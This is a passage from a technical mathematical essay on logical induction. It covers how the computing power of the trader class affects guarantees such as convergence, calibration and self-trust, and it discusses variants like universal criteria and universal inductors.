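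Any weighted average of ordinary probability functions is also a probability function. Mercier and colleagues use this fact to average several functions that give every sentence probability 0 or 1, which no evidence can change, into one that does respond to evidence. Averaging is less reliable for logical inductors, because a polynomial-time trader may be able to exploit the average of two inductors even when no such trader can exploit either one.

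The counterexample depends on the gap in strength between $\mathbb{P}$ and $\mathbb{P}'$. It does not settle what happens when each market is also unexploitable by traders who can see the other's prices, or whether the average of two sets of *limiting* prices is always the limit of some inductor. For each fixed $n$, the prices of $\chi_n$ in $\mathbb{P}$ and $\mathbb{P}'$ both converge to the truth, so their average does too. The trader makes money only because the averaged price is still 25 cents off on day $n$.

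## What each guarantee takes from the trader class

To prove that logical inductors have a property, Garrabrant and colleagues suppose that a market lacks it, construct a polynomial-time trader that exploits the market, and conclude that the market is not a logical inductor. The same proof works for another trader class only if that class contains that trader, so each proof gives an idea of how much computing power the guarantee requires of traders.

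The traders below are sketches. They change their orders abruptly at a threshold price, whereas a genuine trader has to change them continuously.

### Guarantees about single sentences

In a logical inductor, the price of every sentence φ converges. Suppose instead that the price falls below 40 cents infinitely often and also rises above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader can buy one share when the price is below 40 cents, sell it when the price is above 60 cents, and repeat. Each round earns more than 20 cents, and the trader never has more than one share at stake. Its program contains the sentence and the two prices, and needs no information about whether φ is true or when the next swing will come. The class has such a trader for every sentence and every pair of rational prices, so if any sentence's price failed to converge, one of these traders could exploit it.

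The trader's orders must depend on whether it already holds a share. A trading strategy has no memory, so the formula for day $n$ has to reconstruct the trader's holdings from the price history. A trader that ignored its holdings might buy more and more shares before selling any, and its possible losses would have no limit. Garrabrant and colleagues reconstruct the holdings with $3n+2$ short equations. Naming a day takes about $\log n$ digits, so writing all the equations takes roughly $n \log n$ steps. This fits easily within a limit of $n^2$ steps but slightly exceeds a linear limit.

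Coherence in the limit needs even less. The theorem is that the limiting prices $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ form a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with the theory. By a 1964 result of Haim Gaifman, this holds if theorems get probability 1, refutable sentences get probability 0, and the probability of "φ or ψ" is the sum of the probabilities of φ and ψ whenever the theory proves that φ and ψ are not both true. Suppose the theory proves this for some φ and ψ, and their prices settle at 30 and 40 cents while "φ or ψ" settles at 50 cents. From some day $s$ onwards, a trader buys a share of "φ or ψ" every day and sells one share each of φ and ψ. It collects 20 cents a day, and the shares cancel out in every plausible world.

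Day $s$ must come after the prices have nearly settled and after the deductive process has excluded the worlds where φ and ψ are both true. The trader cannot detect that day, but it doesn't need to, because $s$ is a constant in its program and the class contains a trader for every value of $s$. Writing the order for day $n$ takes about $\log n$ steps.

Non-dogmatism also concerns the limit. If the theory does not refute φ, then $\mathbb{P}_\infty(\varphi) > 0$, and if the theory does not prove φ, then $\mathbb{P}_\infty(\varphi) < 1$. To exploit a price that tends to 0, a trader sets aside one dollar. It buys one share when the price is below 50 cents, another when it is below 25 cents, another when it is below 12.5 cents, and so on. It never spends more than its dollar, but the number of shares grows without limit. On every day some plausible world makes φ true, and in that world each share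 is worth a dollar. The trader may never collect this money, so the theorem depends on counting profit by plausible worlds. Garrabrant and colleagues (2017) point out that non-dogmatic beliefs are easy to condition on sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

The trader that Garrabrant and colleagues define needs about $n^3 \log n$ steps to write its strategy for day $n$, which is too many for a class limited to $n^2$. But the trader can work only on days 1, 8, 27, 64 and so on, and treat day $m^3$ as its $m$th day. It then needs about $m^3 \log m$ steps on day $n = m^3$, which is less than $n \log n$ and so within the limit. A price that tends to 0 also tends to 0 on these days, so the trader still makes unlimited money. (This modification is derived from the definitions, not taken from a source.) The trader that enforces convergence cannot skip days, because the price might swing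 only on the days it misses.

Non-dogmatism also holds in a stronger form for whole theories. If a computable list of axioms is consistent with the market's theory, the limiting probability that the first $n$ axioms are all true stays above the same positive constant for every $n$. This covers, for example, the infinitely many axioms of ZFC for a market over pure logic. A trader may need a long time to generate the axioms, but it can repeat each one in the list until it has computed the next.

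All of these guarantees concern prices in the limit, and a trader with little computing power can usually wait for them, as the theorem on sparse days suggests.

### Sequences of theorems

Waiting is not an option when a guarantee has a deadline. Garrabrant and colleagues call learning *timely* if the price of the $n$th sentence of a sequence is close to the right value by day $n$, for all large $n$. Their basic theorem of this kind is *provability induction*. If $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \ldots$ is a sequence of theorems and some program writes down $\varphi_n$ in time polynomial in $n$, then

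$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n) = 1.$$

Suppose the price of $\varphi_n$ on day $n$ is below 90 cents infinitely often. A trader buys one share on such a day, waits until every plausible world makes the sentence true, and then looks for the next opportunity. It earns at least 10 cents a round and never has more than one bet open. It doesn't have to prove anything, but it does have to write down $\varphi_n$ by day $n$ and check, however slowly, whether the deductive process has settled its last bet.

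Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the theory cannot prove this in general. It can still prove each instance, "the output on input $n$ is 0, 1 or 2", because the program's run on $n$ supplies a proof. The proof of the $n$th instance may take far longer than $n$ days to appear, but a logical inductor comes to give that instance a high price by day $n$. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, who announced results without proofs. After verifying enough of the claims, Hardy could believe new ones before verifying them.

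Even a very weak class of traders can enforce much of this. Writing down the instance for input $n$ takes about $\log n$ steps, however slow the program is. The same is true of the sentence "no proof of a contradiction in PA has at most $f(n)$ symbols", for any computable function $f$, because the sentence contains a program for $f$ rather than the value $f(n)$. If PA is consistent, every sentence in this sequence is a theorem, and the probability that a logical inductor over PA assigns to the $n$th sentence on day $n$ approaches 1 as $n$ grows, no matter how fast $f$ grows.

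The choice of class matters more when choosing each sentence requires a calculation. For example, the $n$th sentence of a sequence might be "$n$ is prime" if $n$ is prime and "$n$ is not prime" otherwise. Every sentence in this sequence is a theorem of PA, but only a trader that can test whether $n$ is prime can write the sequence down. Provability induction covers the sequences of theorems that traders in the class can produce, and a larger class can produce more of them.

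### Calibration and bias

A forecaster is *calibrated* if about 70 percent of the claims to which she gives probability 0.7 are true. Let $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \ldots$ be a sequence that a polynomial-time program can write down, in which every sentence is provable or refutable. Suppose the price of $\varphi_n$ on day $n$ is between $a$ and $b$ for infinitely many $n$. If the share of true sentences among these $\varphi_n$ converges, its limit is between $a$ and $b$.

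Calibration alone is a weak demand. A forecaster who says 80 percent too often, about claims that are true less often than that, can repair her record by also saying 80 percent about things she knows to be true. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger theorem, which allows other ways of selecting sentences. Give each day a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, computed by a trading formula that a polynomial-time program can write down, so that the weights may depend on the price history. The weights must have an infinite sum. Let $t_i$ be 1 if $\varphi_i$ is provable and 0 if it is refutable. Then the average error

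$$\frac{\sum_{i \le n} w_i \bigl(\mathbb{P}_i(\varphi_i) - t_i\bigr)}{\sum_{i \le n} w_i}$$

comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, and if it converges, it converges to 0.

To see how a trader punishes bias, let every weight be 1 and suppose that from some day on, the market's prices have been at least 10 cents too high on average. A trader that sells a share of every sentence will win in the end, but the deductive process may be slow, and the possible losses on unsettled bets could grow without limit in the meantime. The trader therefore sells in batches. If it has been trading for 1,000 days, it sells 1/20,000 of a share of each of the next 20,000 sentences, so the whole batch puts at most one dollar at risk. Because the batch is twenty times as long as everything before it, the prices in it must be more than 5 cents too high on average. The trader therefore gains over 5 cents once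 the deductive process has settled the batch. It then starts another batch, twenty times as long as all the days so far. (This argument is worked out from the statement of the theorem.)

The trader has to compute the sentences and the weights. For calibration, the weight depends only on today's price for $\varphi_n$, so it is very easy to write down. For the stronger theorem, a larger class of traders allows more ways of selecting sentences, and the market's prices have to be unbiased for all of them.

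Garrabrant and colleagues explain why the average error need not converge. Suppose the sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in each cluster are all true if some very late digit of π is even, and all false otherwise. A reasoner who cannot predict these digits should give each sentence a probability of one half. But at the end of a long true cluster, about 90 percent of all sentences so far are true, so her average error is about 40 percentage points. At the end of a long false cluster, her average error is about as large in the other direction. The average error is guaranteed to converge to zero if a fast enough program can determine how each selected sentence turned out before the market has to price the next one. More computing power makes this condition easier to meet.

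### Which sequences count as random

When nobody can predict the individual sentences of a sequence, the sensible probability is the frequency with which they are true. Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence of provable or refutable sentences *pseudorandom* with frequency $p$ if every permitted weighting gives the same frequency of truth:

$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{\sum_{i \le n} w_i\, t_i}{\sum_{i \le n} w_i} = p.$$

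The permitted weightings are the same as before, so they include every selection a polynomial-time trader could make using the day number and the prices. If a polynomial-time program can write down a pseudorandom sequence, $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n)$ tends to $p$.

Suppose the price is more than 10 cents below $p$ infinitely often. A trader can buy on exactly those days. This selection is a permitted weighting, so the sentences the trader buys are true with frequency $p$, and it gains more than 10 cents per share on average. It trades in batches to keep its possible losses bounded. The trader only has to write down the sentences and compare their prices with a number.

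A simple trader can enforce the right price for a pseudorandom sequence, but whether a sequence is pseudorandom depends on what every trader in the class can compute, so enlarging the class leaves fewer pseudorandom sequences.

Programs can compute the first $n$ digits of π in time polynomial in $n$, so the sequence of sentences "the $n$th digit of π is a 7" is not pseudorandom for polynomial-time traders, and they force its prices towards 0 or 1. Garrabrant and colleagues use much later digits in their main example, those at position $\mathrm{Ack}(n,n)$, where the Ackermann function $\mathrm{Ack}$ is computable but grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. If no polynomial-time trader can find a pattern in these digits, a logical inductor prices the claim that the digit at position $\mathrm{Ack}(n,n)$ is a 7 at about 0.1. Traders allowed a running time polynomial in $\mathrm{Ack}(n,n)$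 could compute the digit, so the prices of these sentences approach 0 or 1 in a market they cannot exploit.

Pseudorandomness also depends on the market, because the weights may use its prices. In the average of two inductors described earlier, the prices reveal which sentences $\chi_n$ are true, so the sequence is not pseudorandom relative to that market.

### Trusting future prices

*Self-trust* relates today's prices to those on a later day $f(n)$. Roughly, if we ask a logical inductor how likely $\varphi_n$ is, given that its price on day $f(n)$ will be above $p$, the answer is at least $p$. To state this exactly, let $I_n$ be a number that is 0 if the price of $\varphi_n$ on day $f(n)$ is at most $p$, rises continuously to 1 just above $p$, and stays at 1 for higher prices. Let $[\varphi_n]$ be 1 if $\varphi_n$ is true and 0 if not. Then

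$$\mathbb{E}_n\bigl([\varphi_n] \cdot I_n\bigr) \;\ge\; p \cdot \mathbb{E}_n(I_n) - \varepsilon_n, \qquad \varepsilon_n \to 0.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_n(X)$ is the market's expected value for a quantity $X$ between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues define it as the average price on day $n$ of the $n$ sentences "$X > 0$", "$X > 1/n$", ..., "$X > (n-1)/n$".

Suppose that $p$ is 0.95 and that $I_n$ has an expected value of 20 cents. By the inequality, $[\varphi_n] \cdot I_n$ should cost at least about 19 cents. If it costs only 15 cents, a trader can buy one unit of it and sell 0.95 units of $I_n$, which leaves the trader with 4 cents. The trader then checks the price of $\varphi_n$ on day $f(n)$. If the price is 95 cents or less, both quantities are 0 and the trader keeps its 4 cents. If the price is high enough that $I_n$ is 1, the trader owes 95 cents and effectively owns one share of $\varphi_n$,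 which it can sell for more than 95 cents. If $I_n$ is between 0 and 1, the trader sells that fraction of a share. It makes at least 4 cents in each case.

The trader has to write orders for about $2n$ sentences and notice when day $f(n)$ arrives. Garrabrant and colleagues require $f(n)$ to be greater than $n$ and computable in time polynomial in $f(n)$, so day $f(n)$ can be very distant. The sentences in the trader's order mention the future price, but the trader can wait for that price and read it off the list of prices instead of running the market's program. A larger trader class extends self-trust to more sequences of sentences and more schedules $f$.

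The table sets the theorems side by side. Its last column compares the polynomial-time class with larger ones.

| Guarantee | Trader that punishes a failure | What it must compute | Effect of a larger class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Buys φ when it is cheap, sells when it is dear | Its own holdings, from past prices | None |
| Coherence in the limit | Repeats one fixed order from day $s$ on | Whether day $s$ has come | None |
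| Non-dogmatism | Buys φ at ever lower prices with one dollar | Its own past purchases | None |
| Provability induction | Buys underpriced theorems one at a time | The $n$th theorem, by day $n$ | More sequences of theorems learned on time |
| Calibration and lack of bias | Bets against the bias in ever longer batches | The sentences and the weights | More selections on which prices must be right on average |
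| Pseudorandom frequencies | Bets whenever the price is away from $p$ | The sentences | Fewer sequences count as random |
| Self-trust | Bets now and closes the bet on day $f(n)$ | The sentences and the day $f(n)$ | More sequences and schedules covered |

### What closure under polynomials buys

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that checking the $n$th sentence on day $n$ is an arbitrary choice. A reasoner who learned one theorem a day from a sequence she could have written out much faster would not be very impressive. For polynomial-time traders, however, the choice makes little difference.

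Suppose that writing down $\varphi_m$ takes $m^2$ steps, and consider the sequence whose $n$th sentence is $\varphi_{n^2}$. Writing down this sentence takes $(n^2)^2 = n^4$ steps, which is still polynomial in $n$, so provability induction applies to the new sequence too, and $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_{n^2})$ also tends to 1. If convergence is fast enough, the price of the millionth theorem should already be close to 1 on day 1,000. The same argument works if the index $n^2$ is replaced by $2n$, $10n^3+3$ or any other polynomial. Another theorem guarantees that the price of $\varphi_n$ stays close to 1 after day $n$.

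If traders are limited to a constant times $n^2$ steps on day $n$, they can still write down $\varphi_n$, and also $\varphi_{2n}$, which takes only four times as many steps. But on day 1,000, $\varphi_{n^2}$ is the millionth sentence, which takes a trillion steps to write, while the limit is a constant times one million. The argument therefore fails for $\varphi_{n^2}$, and "the $n$th theorem by day $n$" becomes a substantive choice of speed. This removes the reason to expect the right price for $\varphi_{n^2}$, but it does not prove that some market withstands all the quadratic traders and still misprices it.

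The argument still holds for sequences that can be written quickly. In the sentence "the output on input $n^2$ is 0, 1 or 2", the input has about twice as many digits as $n$, and the sentence for input $2^n$ takes about $n$ steps to write. Quadratic traders can produce both sequences.

Closure also makes bookkeeping free. The trader behind provability induction may have bought any of the earlier sentences, depending on their prices, and its formula for day $n$ has to work out whether it still has an open bet. To do this, it names $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \ldots, \varphi_n$. If $\varphi_i$ takes $i^2$ steps to write, the whole list takes about $n^3/3$ steps. A polynomial-time trader can afford this, but a quadratic one cannot. For quadratic traders, the proof as it stands covers only sequences whose $n$th sentence takes roughly $n$ steps to write. (The comparison with quadratic traders is derived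 from the definitions.)

### The price of "n is prime"

We can estimate how much the trader class affects a single price by considering the sentence "$n$ is prime" for $n$ near $1{,}000{,}000$. The estimate is heuristic, because the theorems constrain prices only as $n$ grows without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if we change its prices on any finite number of days, so no class of traders guarantees anything about day 1,000,000 in particular. We have to assume that the market's prices already reflect whatever patterns its traders can exploit, and that the primes near a million look irregular except for their lack of small divisors.

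Near a large number $N$, about one number in $\ln N$ is prime. For $N = 1{,}000{,}000$ this is one in 13.8, or 7.2 percent. Consider traders who know this density but cannot tell one number from another of similar size. If the market quoted 12 cents for every sentence "$n$ is prime", they would sell, and if it quoted 4 cents, they would buy. They leave a market that quotes 7 cents alone. (They would also leave alone a market with the correct prices of 0 and 1, so they permit the 7 percent without insisting on it.)

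Now add traders who can test whether $n$ is divisible by 2, 3 or 5. They sell "$n$ is prime" at 7 cents whenever $n$ fails a test, and never lose. The share of numbers that pass all three tests is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} \cdot \tfrac{4}{5} = \tfrac{4}{15},$$

and every prime in this range is among them. The frequency of primes among the numbers that pass is therefore about $0.072 \div 4/15$, or 27 percent. The traders buy these shares at 7 cents and gain 20 cents on average, until the market quotes 0 for the numbers that fail and about 27 cents for the rest.

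Polynomial-time traders can determine whether $n$ is prime. A composite number always has a prime divisor no larger than its square root, so for $n$ near a million, about 1,000 trial divisions are enough, well within a limit of $n^2$ steps. Other tests take time polynomial in the number of *digits* of $n$, so traders much weaker than these could also force the price to 0 or 1.

| Sentence | Density only | Division by 2, 3 and 5 | Polynomial time |
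|---|---|---|---|
| "1,000,001 is prime" (false: 101 × 9,901) | 7% | 27% | 0% |
| "1,000,002 is prime" (false: even) | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| "1,000,003 is prime" (true) | 7% | 27% | 100% |

It is not obvious what mistake the reasoner who says 7 percent makes. She is calibrated, since about 7 percent of the numbers she gives this probability to are prime. No trader in her class can select numbers for which her probability is too high or too low on average. She would lose money to anyone who can divide by 2, but the reasoner who says 27 percent would lose money too, to anyone who can also divide by 7.

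Her mistake is easier to identify if the rest of her price list shows that she knows more. Suppose that she gives "1,000,002 is even" a probability of 100 percent and "1,000,002 is prime" a probability of 7 percent. For numbers greater than 2, these sentences exclude each other. A trader can sell one share of each for $1.07 and will have to pay out at most one dollar. This trader does not need to divide anything. It only has to write down the two sentences for each $n$ and notice when their prices add up to more than a dollar. If the class contains this trader, the reasoner can keep saying 7 percent only if she is also unsure which numbers are even. (This, too, is worked out from the definitions.)

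She may have to do far more work than any of her traders to compute her prices, as the existence construction does, and she could easily test whether 1,000,002 is even. But if she never does and prices evenness at 50 percent as well, her beliefs are consistent with each other and no trader in the density-only class can exploit them. She therefore still satisfies the criterion for that class.

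## Success against one deductive process or against all of them

Suppose a sensor records each day whether a certain lamp is lit. Let $b_n$ be the sentence "the lamp is lit on day $n$", and suppose the lamp never goes out, so the deductive process $D$ adds $b_n$ on day $n$ for every $n$. A market can satisfy the criterion for $D$ without reading the sensor. Its program can contain the rule "the lamp is lit every day", generate the sets $D_1, D_2, \ldots$ from that rule, and run the existence construction on them. The market's prices would then stay the same even if the lamp went out.

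Suppose someone does, and let $E$ be the process that adds "not $b_n$" on day $n$. By provability induction, the market's price for $b_n$ on day $n$ approaches 1. A trader sells one share of $b_n$ on day $n$. Since $E$ refutes the sentence the same day, the trader keeps the price, which is soon almost a dollar a day, and risks nothing. The argument applies to every logical inductor over $D$, so no market is a logical inductor over both processes. (This example is worked out from the definitions.)

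The published criterion compares one fixed sequence of prices with one fixed sequence of proofs. It therefore does not distinguish a market that learns about the lamp from a market whose program contains the answer.

### One method for every process

We can tell them apart only by judging the procedure that sets the prices. Let a *method* be a program that receives the sets $D_1, \ldots, D_n$ and returns the price list for day $n$. A method satisfies the *universal criterion* if, given any deductive process, it produces a logical inductor over that process. A method that ignores its input and assumes the lamp is lit fails on $E$.

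The construction that Garrabrant and colleagues use to prove that logical inductors exist satisfies the universal criterion, because it takes any deductive process as input and uses only $D_1, \ldots, D_n$ to set the prices for day $n$.

Theories of learning from data usually require a predictor to succeed on a whole class of sequences. A predictor that always predicts 1 is perfect on a sequence of ones, but it would not count as a theory of induction. Solomonoff's mixture learns to predict every computable sequence.

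The universal criterion also restricts prices that the original criterion leaves free. Suppose that a process never settles some sentence φ, that the method's price for φ converges to 0.3, and that a second process agrees with the first until day $t$, when it refutes φ. The method receives the same sets under both processes before day $t$, so it must assign the same prices. If $t$ is large, its price for φ just before the refutation is still close to 0.3. The original criterion, applied to the second process alone, would allow a market to price φ at 0 from the first day, because it never constrains prices on a finite number of days.

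One might expect Putnam's diagonal argument to rule out a universal method. Given a computable method, we can define a process that waits for the method's price for $b_n$ on day $n$, then makes $b_n$ true if the price is below one half and false otherwise, and announces the result on day $n+1$. This process is computable because the method is. But the existence theorem covers it like any other, and the method's price for $b_n$ on day $n$ approaches one half. If it were below 40 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy a share each time and collect a dollar the next day. Putnam would have counted a probability stuck near one half as a failure to learn the pattern. The universal criterion counts it as a success, because no polynomial-time trader can do better. (This, too, is derived from the definitions.)

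### A market that is right from the first day

Suppose again that the lamp is lit every day, and consider a simpler market that, from the first day, prices every sentence about the lamp at 1 if it is true and at 0 if it is false. This market is not a logical inductor. On day $n$ a trader can take $n$ shares of "the lamp is dark on day $n+1$" for nothing. On day 1,000 it holds 1,000 shares of "the lamp is dark on day 1,001", which are worth 1,000 dollars in some plausible worlds. Those shares are worthless the next day, but by then the trader has 1,001 shares of the corresponding sentence about day 1,002. The trader never makes any money, but its net worth is never negative and has no upper bound over all days and plausible worlds, so it exploits the market.

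*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, a forum post published by April 2018 under the pseudonym Diffractor, proves a general result of this kind about markets whose prices never change. Such prices must at least obey the laws of probability, since otherwise a trader could repeat the same risk-free trade every day.

Suppose the deductive process proves nothing about a sequence of bits. For each $m$, there are $2^m$ sentences that each specify the first $m$ bits. Exactly one of them is true, so their prices add up to 1, and at least one costs no more than $2^{-m}$. A trader works through all the sentences in order of length. Each day it sells whatever it bought the day before and spends a dollar on the next sentence. Because prices never change, it always gets its dollar back and never has more than that dollar at risk. Among the 1,024 sentences about the first ten bits, at least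 one costs at most 1/1,024 of a dollar. On the day the trader buys that sentence, the trader's net worth is at least 1,023 dollars in the plausible worlds where the sentence is true, and the corresponding figure for twenty bits is over a million dollars.

(A strict trading formula cannot divide by a price that might be zero. The trader can instead buy $2^m/\max(1, 2^m p)$ shares at price $p$, which never costs more than a dollar and comes to $2^m$ shares whenever $p$ is at most $2^{-m}$.)

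A deductive process for arithmetic also allows such bits, because by Gödel's theorem it leaves infinitely many sentences undecided. The post builds its bits from a series of consistency statements. A reply points out that some of these statements imply others, so not every combination of truth values is possible, and suggests using self-referential sentences instead.

The result applies to the limiting prices $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ of any logical inductor over PA. These prices are not computable, so they could not form a market in any case. Separately, the trader would exploit a reasoner who held them from the start and never changed them, so that reasoner would fail the criterion that the inductor satisfies. The trader does not exploit an actual inductor, because the inductor's prices change over time. Either the low-priced sentences have risen in price by the time the trader buys them, or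 its losses on resale grow without bound.

### Which profits should count

Diffractor concludes that the criterion seems too strong. The proofs in *Logical Induction* fall into two groups. Some rely on arbitrage, where a trader profits no matter what turns out to be true. Others rely on the rule that a market may not price anything too low, because a trader could then get rich in some possible world. Diffractor attributes the problem to this rule and suggests two ways to relax it.

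One suggestion is to count a trader's gains only if they are unlimited in a set of worlds with positive probability. This doesn't help a constant market that treats the bits as fair coin tosses. The trader buys every sentence in turn, so in *every* world there is a day on which it holds the true sentence about the first $m$ bits, for each $m$, and is worth $2^m - 1$ dollars. (This objection is derived here.)

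The other suggestion is to require that the trader's net worth tend to infinity in some world, so that brief spikes no longer count. The reply to the post sketches a trader that would still exploit any constant market. It looks for a sequence of sentences in which the conjunction of the first $n$ has a price of at most $2^{-n}$, and it spends $2^{-n}$ dollars on each conjunction. If a conjunction is too expensive, the trader resells it at the price it paid and tries another sentence. In a world where all the chosen sentences are true, its first $n$ purchases give it at least $n$ shares that pay a dollar each, and it has spent at most one dollar in total.

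Requiring both conditions at once does admit constant markets, if their own prices supply the probabilities of worlds. Every trade at such prices has an average value of zero, so a trader's average net worth is always zero. If its losses were bounded and its net worth tended to infinity with positive probability, the average would tend to infinity too. (This argument is also our own.)

An unpublished criterion, known only from informal descriptions in online discussions, also admits constant markets. Under this weaker criterion, a trader reportedly exploits a market only if it actually makes money. One of the researchers who worked on it recalled a theorem that any method satisfying the weaker criterion on every deductive process also satisfies the original criterion on every process. The researcher credited Sam Eisenstat with most of the proof, but was speaking from memory and allowed that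 the theorem might need further technical assumptions. If the theorem holds, the choice between the two criteria matters only for markets made to fit a particular process. The same researcher thought the 2016 paper should have made success on every process the central requirement, because a market that succeeds on one process may do so only because it was built with foreknowledge of that process.

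The lamp example gives some idea of why a method that relies on foreknowledge fails when it must succeed against every deductive process. A method that always prices darkness at zero loses no real money while the lamp stays lit. But on a process where the lamp is dark every tenth day, the trader who gets shares in darkness for free collects real money repeatedly.

To see what depends on merely possible gains, we can define a simple variant that counts only guaranteed ones. (The variant and the results about it are worked out here. It is not the unpublished criterion.) Let a trader's guaranteed net worth on day $n$ be its lowest value in any plausible world:

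$$g_n = \inf_{\mathbb{W} \in \mathcal{PC}(D_n)} \mathbb{W}\Bigl(\sum_{i \le n} T_i(\mathbb{P})\Bigr).$$

A market satisfies the variant if no trader in the class has a $g_n$ that is bounded below but not above. Every logical inductor satisfies it, because a trader with unbounded guaranteed gains also has unbounded possible gains.

So does the market whose prices match the truth about the lamp from the first day. In the true world, every share is worth exactly what the trader paid for it, so the trader's net worth there is always zero. That world is plausible every day, so $g_n$ is never positive. No trader, however much computing power it has, can exploit this market. The variant therefore allows a market to be certain early, as long as it is correct.

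The variant also allows unjustified certainty. Suppose that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency, so adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" gives another consistent theory. Let $\mathbb{Q}$ be a logical inductor over this enlarged theory, with a deductive process that consists of the PA proofs and the new axiom. $\mathbb{Q}$ becomes certain that PA is inconsistent, although PA does not prove this. It still satisfies the variant when judged using the PA proofs alone. The new axiom only removes plausible worlds, so any trader with unlimited guaranteed gains without the axiom would also have them with it. That trader would exploit $\mathbb{Q}$ over the enlarged theory, which is impossible because $\mathbb{Q}$ is a logical inductor over that theory.

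The variant keeps the guarantees whose proofs use traders that take their profit in cash or wait for their bets to settle, including convergence, provability induction and calibration. It loses non-dogmatism, because the trader in that proof may hold shares forever as their price keeps falling, without ever receiving a payout.

Requiring success on every process does not restore non-dogmatism. A method can assume some axiom α and act as a logical inductor over the given process with α added. If the process refutes α, the method switches to the ordinary construction, and its earlier prices affect only finitely many days. This method satisfies the variant on every process, yet its price for α approaches 1 on every process that neither proves nor refutes α. If the recalled theorem is correct, the unpublished criterion must count something besides guaranteed gains.

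### One inductor, many theories

*Universal Inductors*, a forum post from soon after the 2016 paper, proposes running the construction once and treating proofs as evidence, instead of running it again for each deductive process. A universal inductor is a computable sequence of probability distributions over infinite bit strings. If we read the $n$th bit as the truth value of the $n$th atomic sentence, each distribution gives a price to every sentence built from these atoms. The resulting market must be a logical inductor over the *empty* deductive process, which never proves anything.

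Unlike the prices of an ordinary inductor, these prices obey the laws of probability on every single day. Conditional probabilities therefore make sense from the start. To get a market for a process $D$, let $\delta_n$ be the conjunction of all the sentences in $D_n$ and set

$$\mathbb{Q}_n(\psi) = \frac{\mathbb{P}_n(\psi \wedge \delta_n)}{\mathbb{P}_n(\delta_n)}.$$

If $\delta_n$ has probability 0.02 and "ψ and $\delta_n$" has probability 0.015, the new price of ψ is 75 cents. According to the post, which gives no proofs, conditioning in this way yields a logical inductor over any consistent process. The same universal inductor thus works for PA, ZFC or any other consistent theory, depending on the proofs we condition on. In a related theorem, Garrabrant and colleagues show that conditioning an ordinary inductor on a sentence ψ gives a logical inductor over the same process with ψ added.

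Buying a sentence in the conditional market corresponds to making a bet in the original market that is void if $\delta_n$ is false. In the example, a trader buys one share of "ψ and $\delta_n$" and sells 0.75 shares of $\delta_n$, which cancels the cost. It gains 25 cents if both sentences are true, loses 75 cents if only $\delta_n$ is true, and otherwise breaks even. Now suppose that some trader exploits the conditional market over $D$, and that all its trades are translated in this way. In a world that first conflicts with $D$ on day $t$, every bet from that day on is void, so the trader's net worth stays what it was on day $t-1$. The world was still plausible then, so the trader's losses remain bounded. In worlds that agree with $D$, its gains are the same as in the conditional market. The translated trader therefore exploits the original market, which is impossible.

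This argument requires a trader to write down $\delta_n$ in time polynomial in $n$, a condition missing from the post. Delaying the proofs can meet it. By the stronger form of non-dogmatism for whole theories, the limiting probability of $\delta_n$ stays above a positive constant, so the division is harmless.

For processes that meet this condition, conditioning removes much of the dependence on the order of proofs. On day $n$ the price depends on the set $D_n$ but not on the order in which its sentences arrived. In the ordinary construction the order can matter, because it affects which traders have run out of money. The limiting prices do not even depend on the speed of the process. Garrabrant and colleagues show that when the limiting prices of an efficiently computable sequence of sentences converge, the price of the $n$th sentence on day $n$ converges to the same value. Hence

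$$\mathbb{Q}_\infty(\psi) = \lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{\mathbb{P}_\infty(\psi \wedge \delta_n)}{\mathbb{P}_\infty(\delta_n)}.$$

As $n$ grows, $\delta_n$ excludes more worlds until only those consistent with the theory remain. The limit is therefore the same for every such process that is complete for the theory. (The derivation of this consequence is our own.)

We still have to choose a universal inductor. *Universal Inductors* asks whether the limits of any two of them dominate each other, meaning that there is a constant $\varepsilon > 0$ such that each gives every finite string of bits more than $\varepsilon$ times the probability that the other gives it. Any two of Solomonoff's universal mixtures dominate each other, so choosing one over the other loses at most a bounded amount of predictive accuracy. The post leaves the question open for logical inductors, but claims that every universal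 inductor's limit dominates Solomonoff's mixture. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a similar theorem for ordinary inductors.

### Coin tosses and other uncomputable processes

The universal criterion covers only computable processes, which excludes a sensor that records coin tosses. The original definition needs this restriction because traders receive the day number and the prices but not the proofs. A trader can contain the program for a computable process and run it, perhaps slowly, but no program can generate the results of random tosses.

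A proposed extension also gives each trader the deductive process's output up to the previous day. The trader may then run in time polynomial in the day number plus the total length of the sentences it receives. The construction that proves existence needs only natural changes, since it already reads the process's output day by day. The sensor may also deliver more than one reading a day.

Suppose that the process reports one toss of a fair coin every day, and that the market infinitely often prices heads on the next toss at 40 cents or less. A trader starts with one dollar and stakes a tenth of its current money on heads each time this happens. At 40 cents, a win multiplies its money by 1.15 and a loss multiplies it by 0.9. One win and one loss together leave it 3.5 percent richer, so with probability 1 its money grows without limit, and it can never lose more than its first dollar. A similar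 trader bets on tails when heads is too expensive. The price must therefore approach one half, with probability 1. To decide how much to stake, the trader has to know how much money it has, and this depends on the earlier tosses, which a trader in the original class never receives. (The example is worked out here.)

The extension also matters when earlier readings help to predict later ones. If a second display repeats each toss ten days later, a trader that has received the toss can bet on the display with certainty, so the market eventually has to price the display correctly. A trader in the original class could enforce this only if the market's other prices revealed the toss. The extension also strengthens the class for some computable processes. A trader that has to run a slow process itself may find a proof long after the process has published it, whereas a trader that receives the output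 has the proof the next day.

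## Why trading strategies must be continuous

Suppose we keep the polynomial time limit but let trading formulas contain a step, so that a trader can buy a share at any price below 50 cents and sell one at 50 cents or more. Then no market satisfies the criterion if the theory can represent computable functions.

### A trader that only reads the price

Let the deductive process be complete for such a theory, and let $\mathbb{P}$ be any market. Let $\chi_n$ be the self-referential sentence that is true exactly when $\mathbb{P}_n(\chi_n) < 1/2$. On a day $n$ when it has no bet open, the trader places the order

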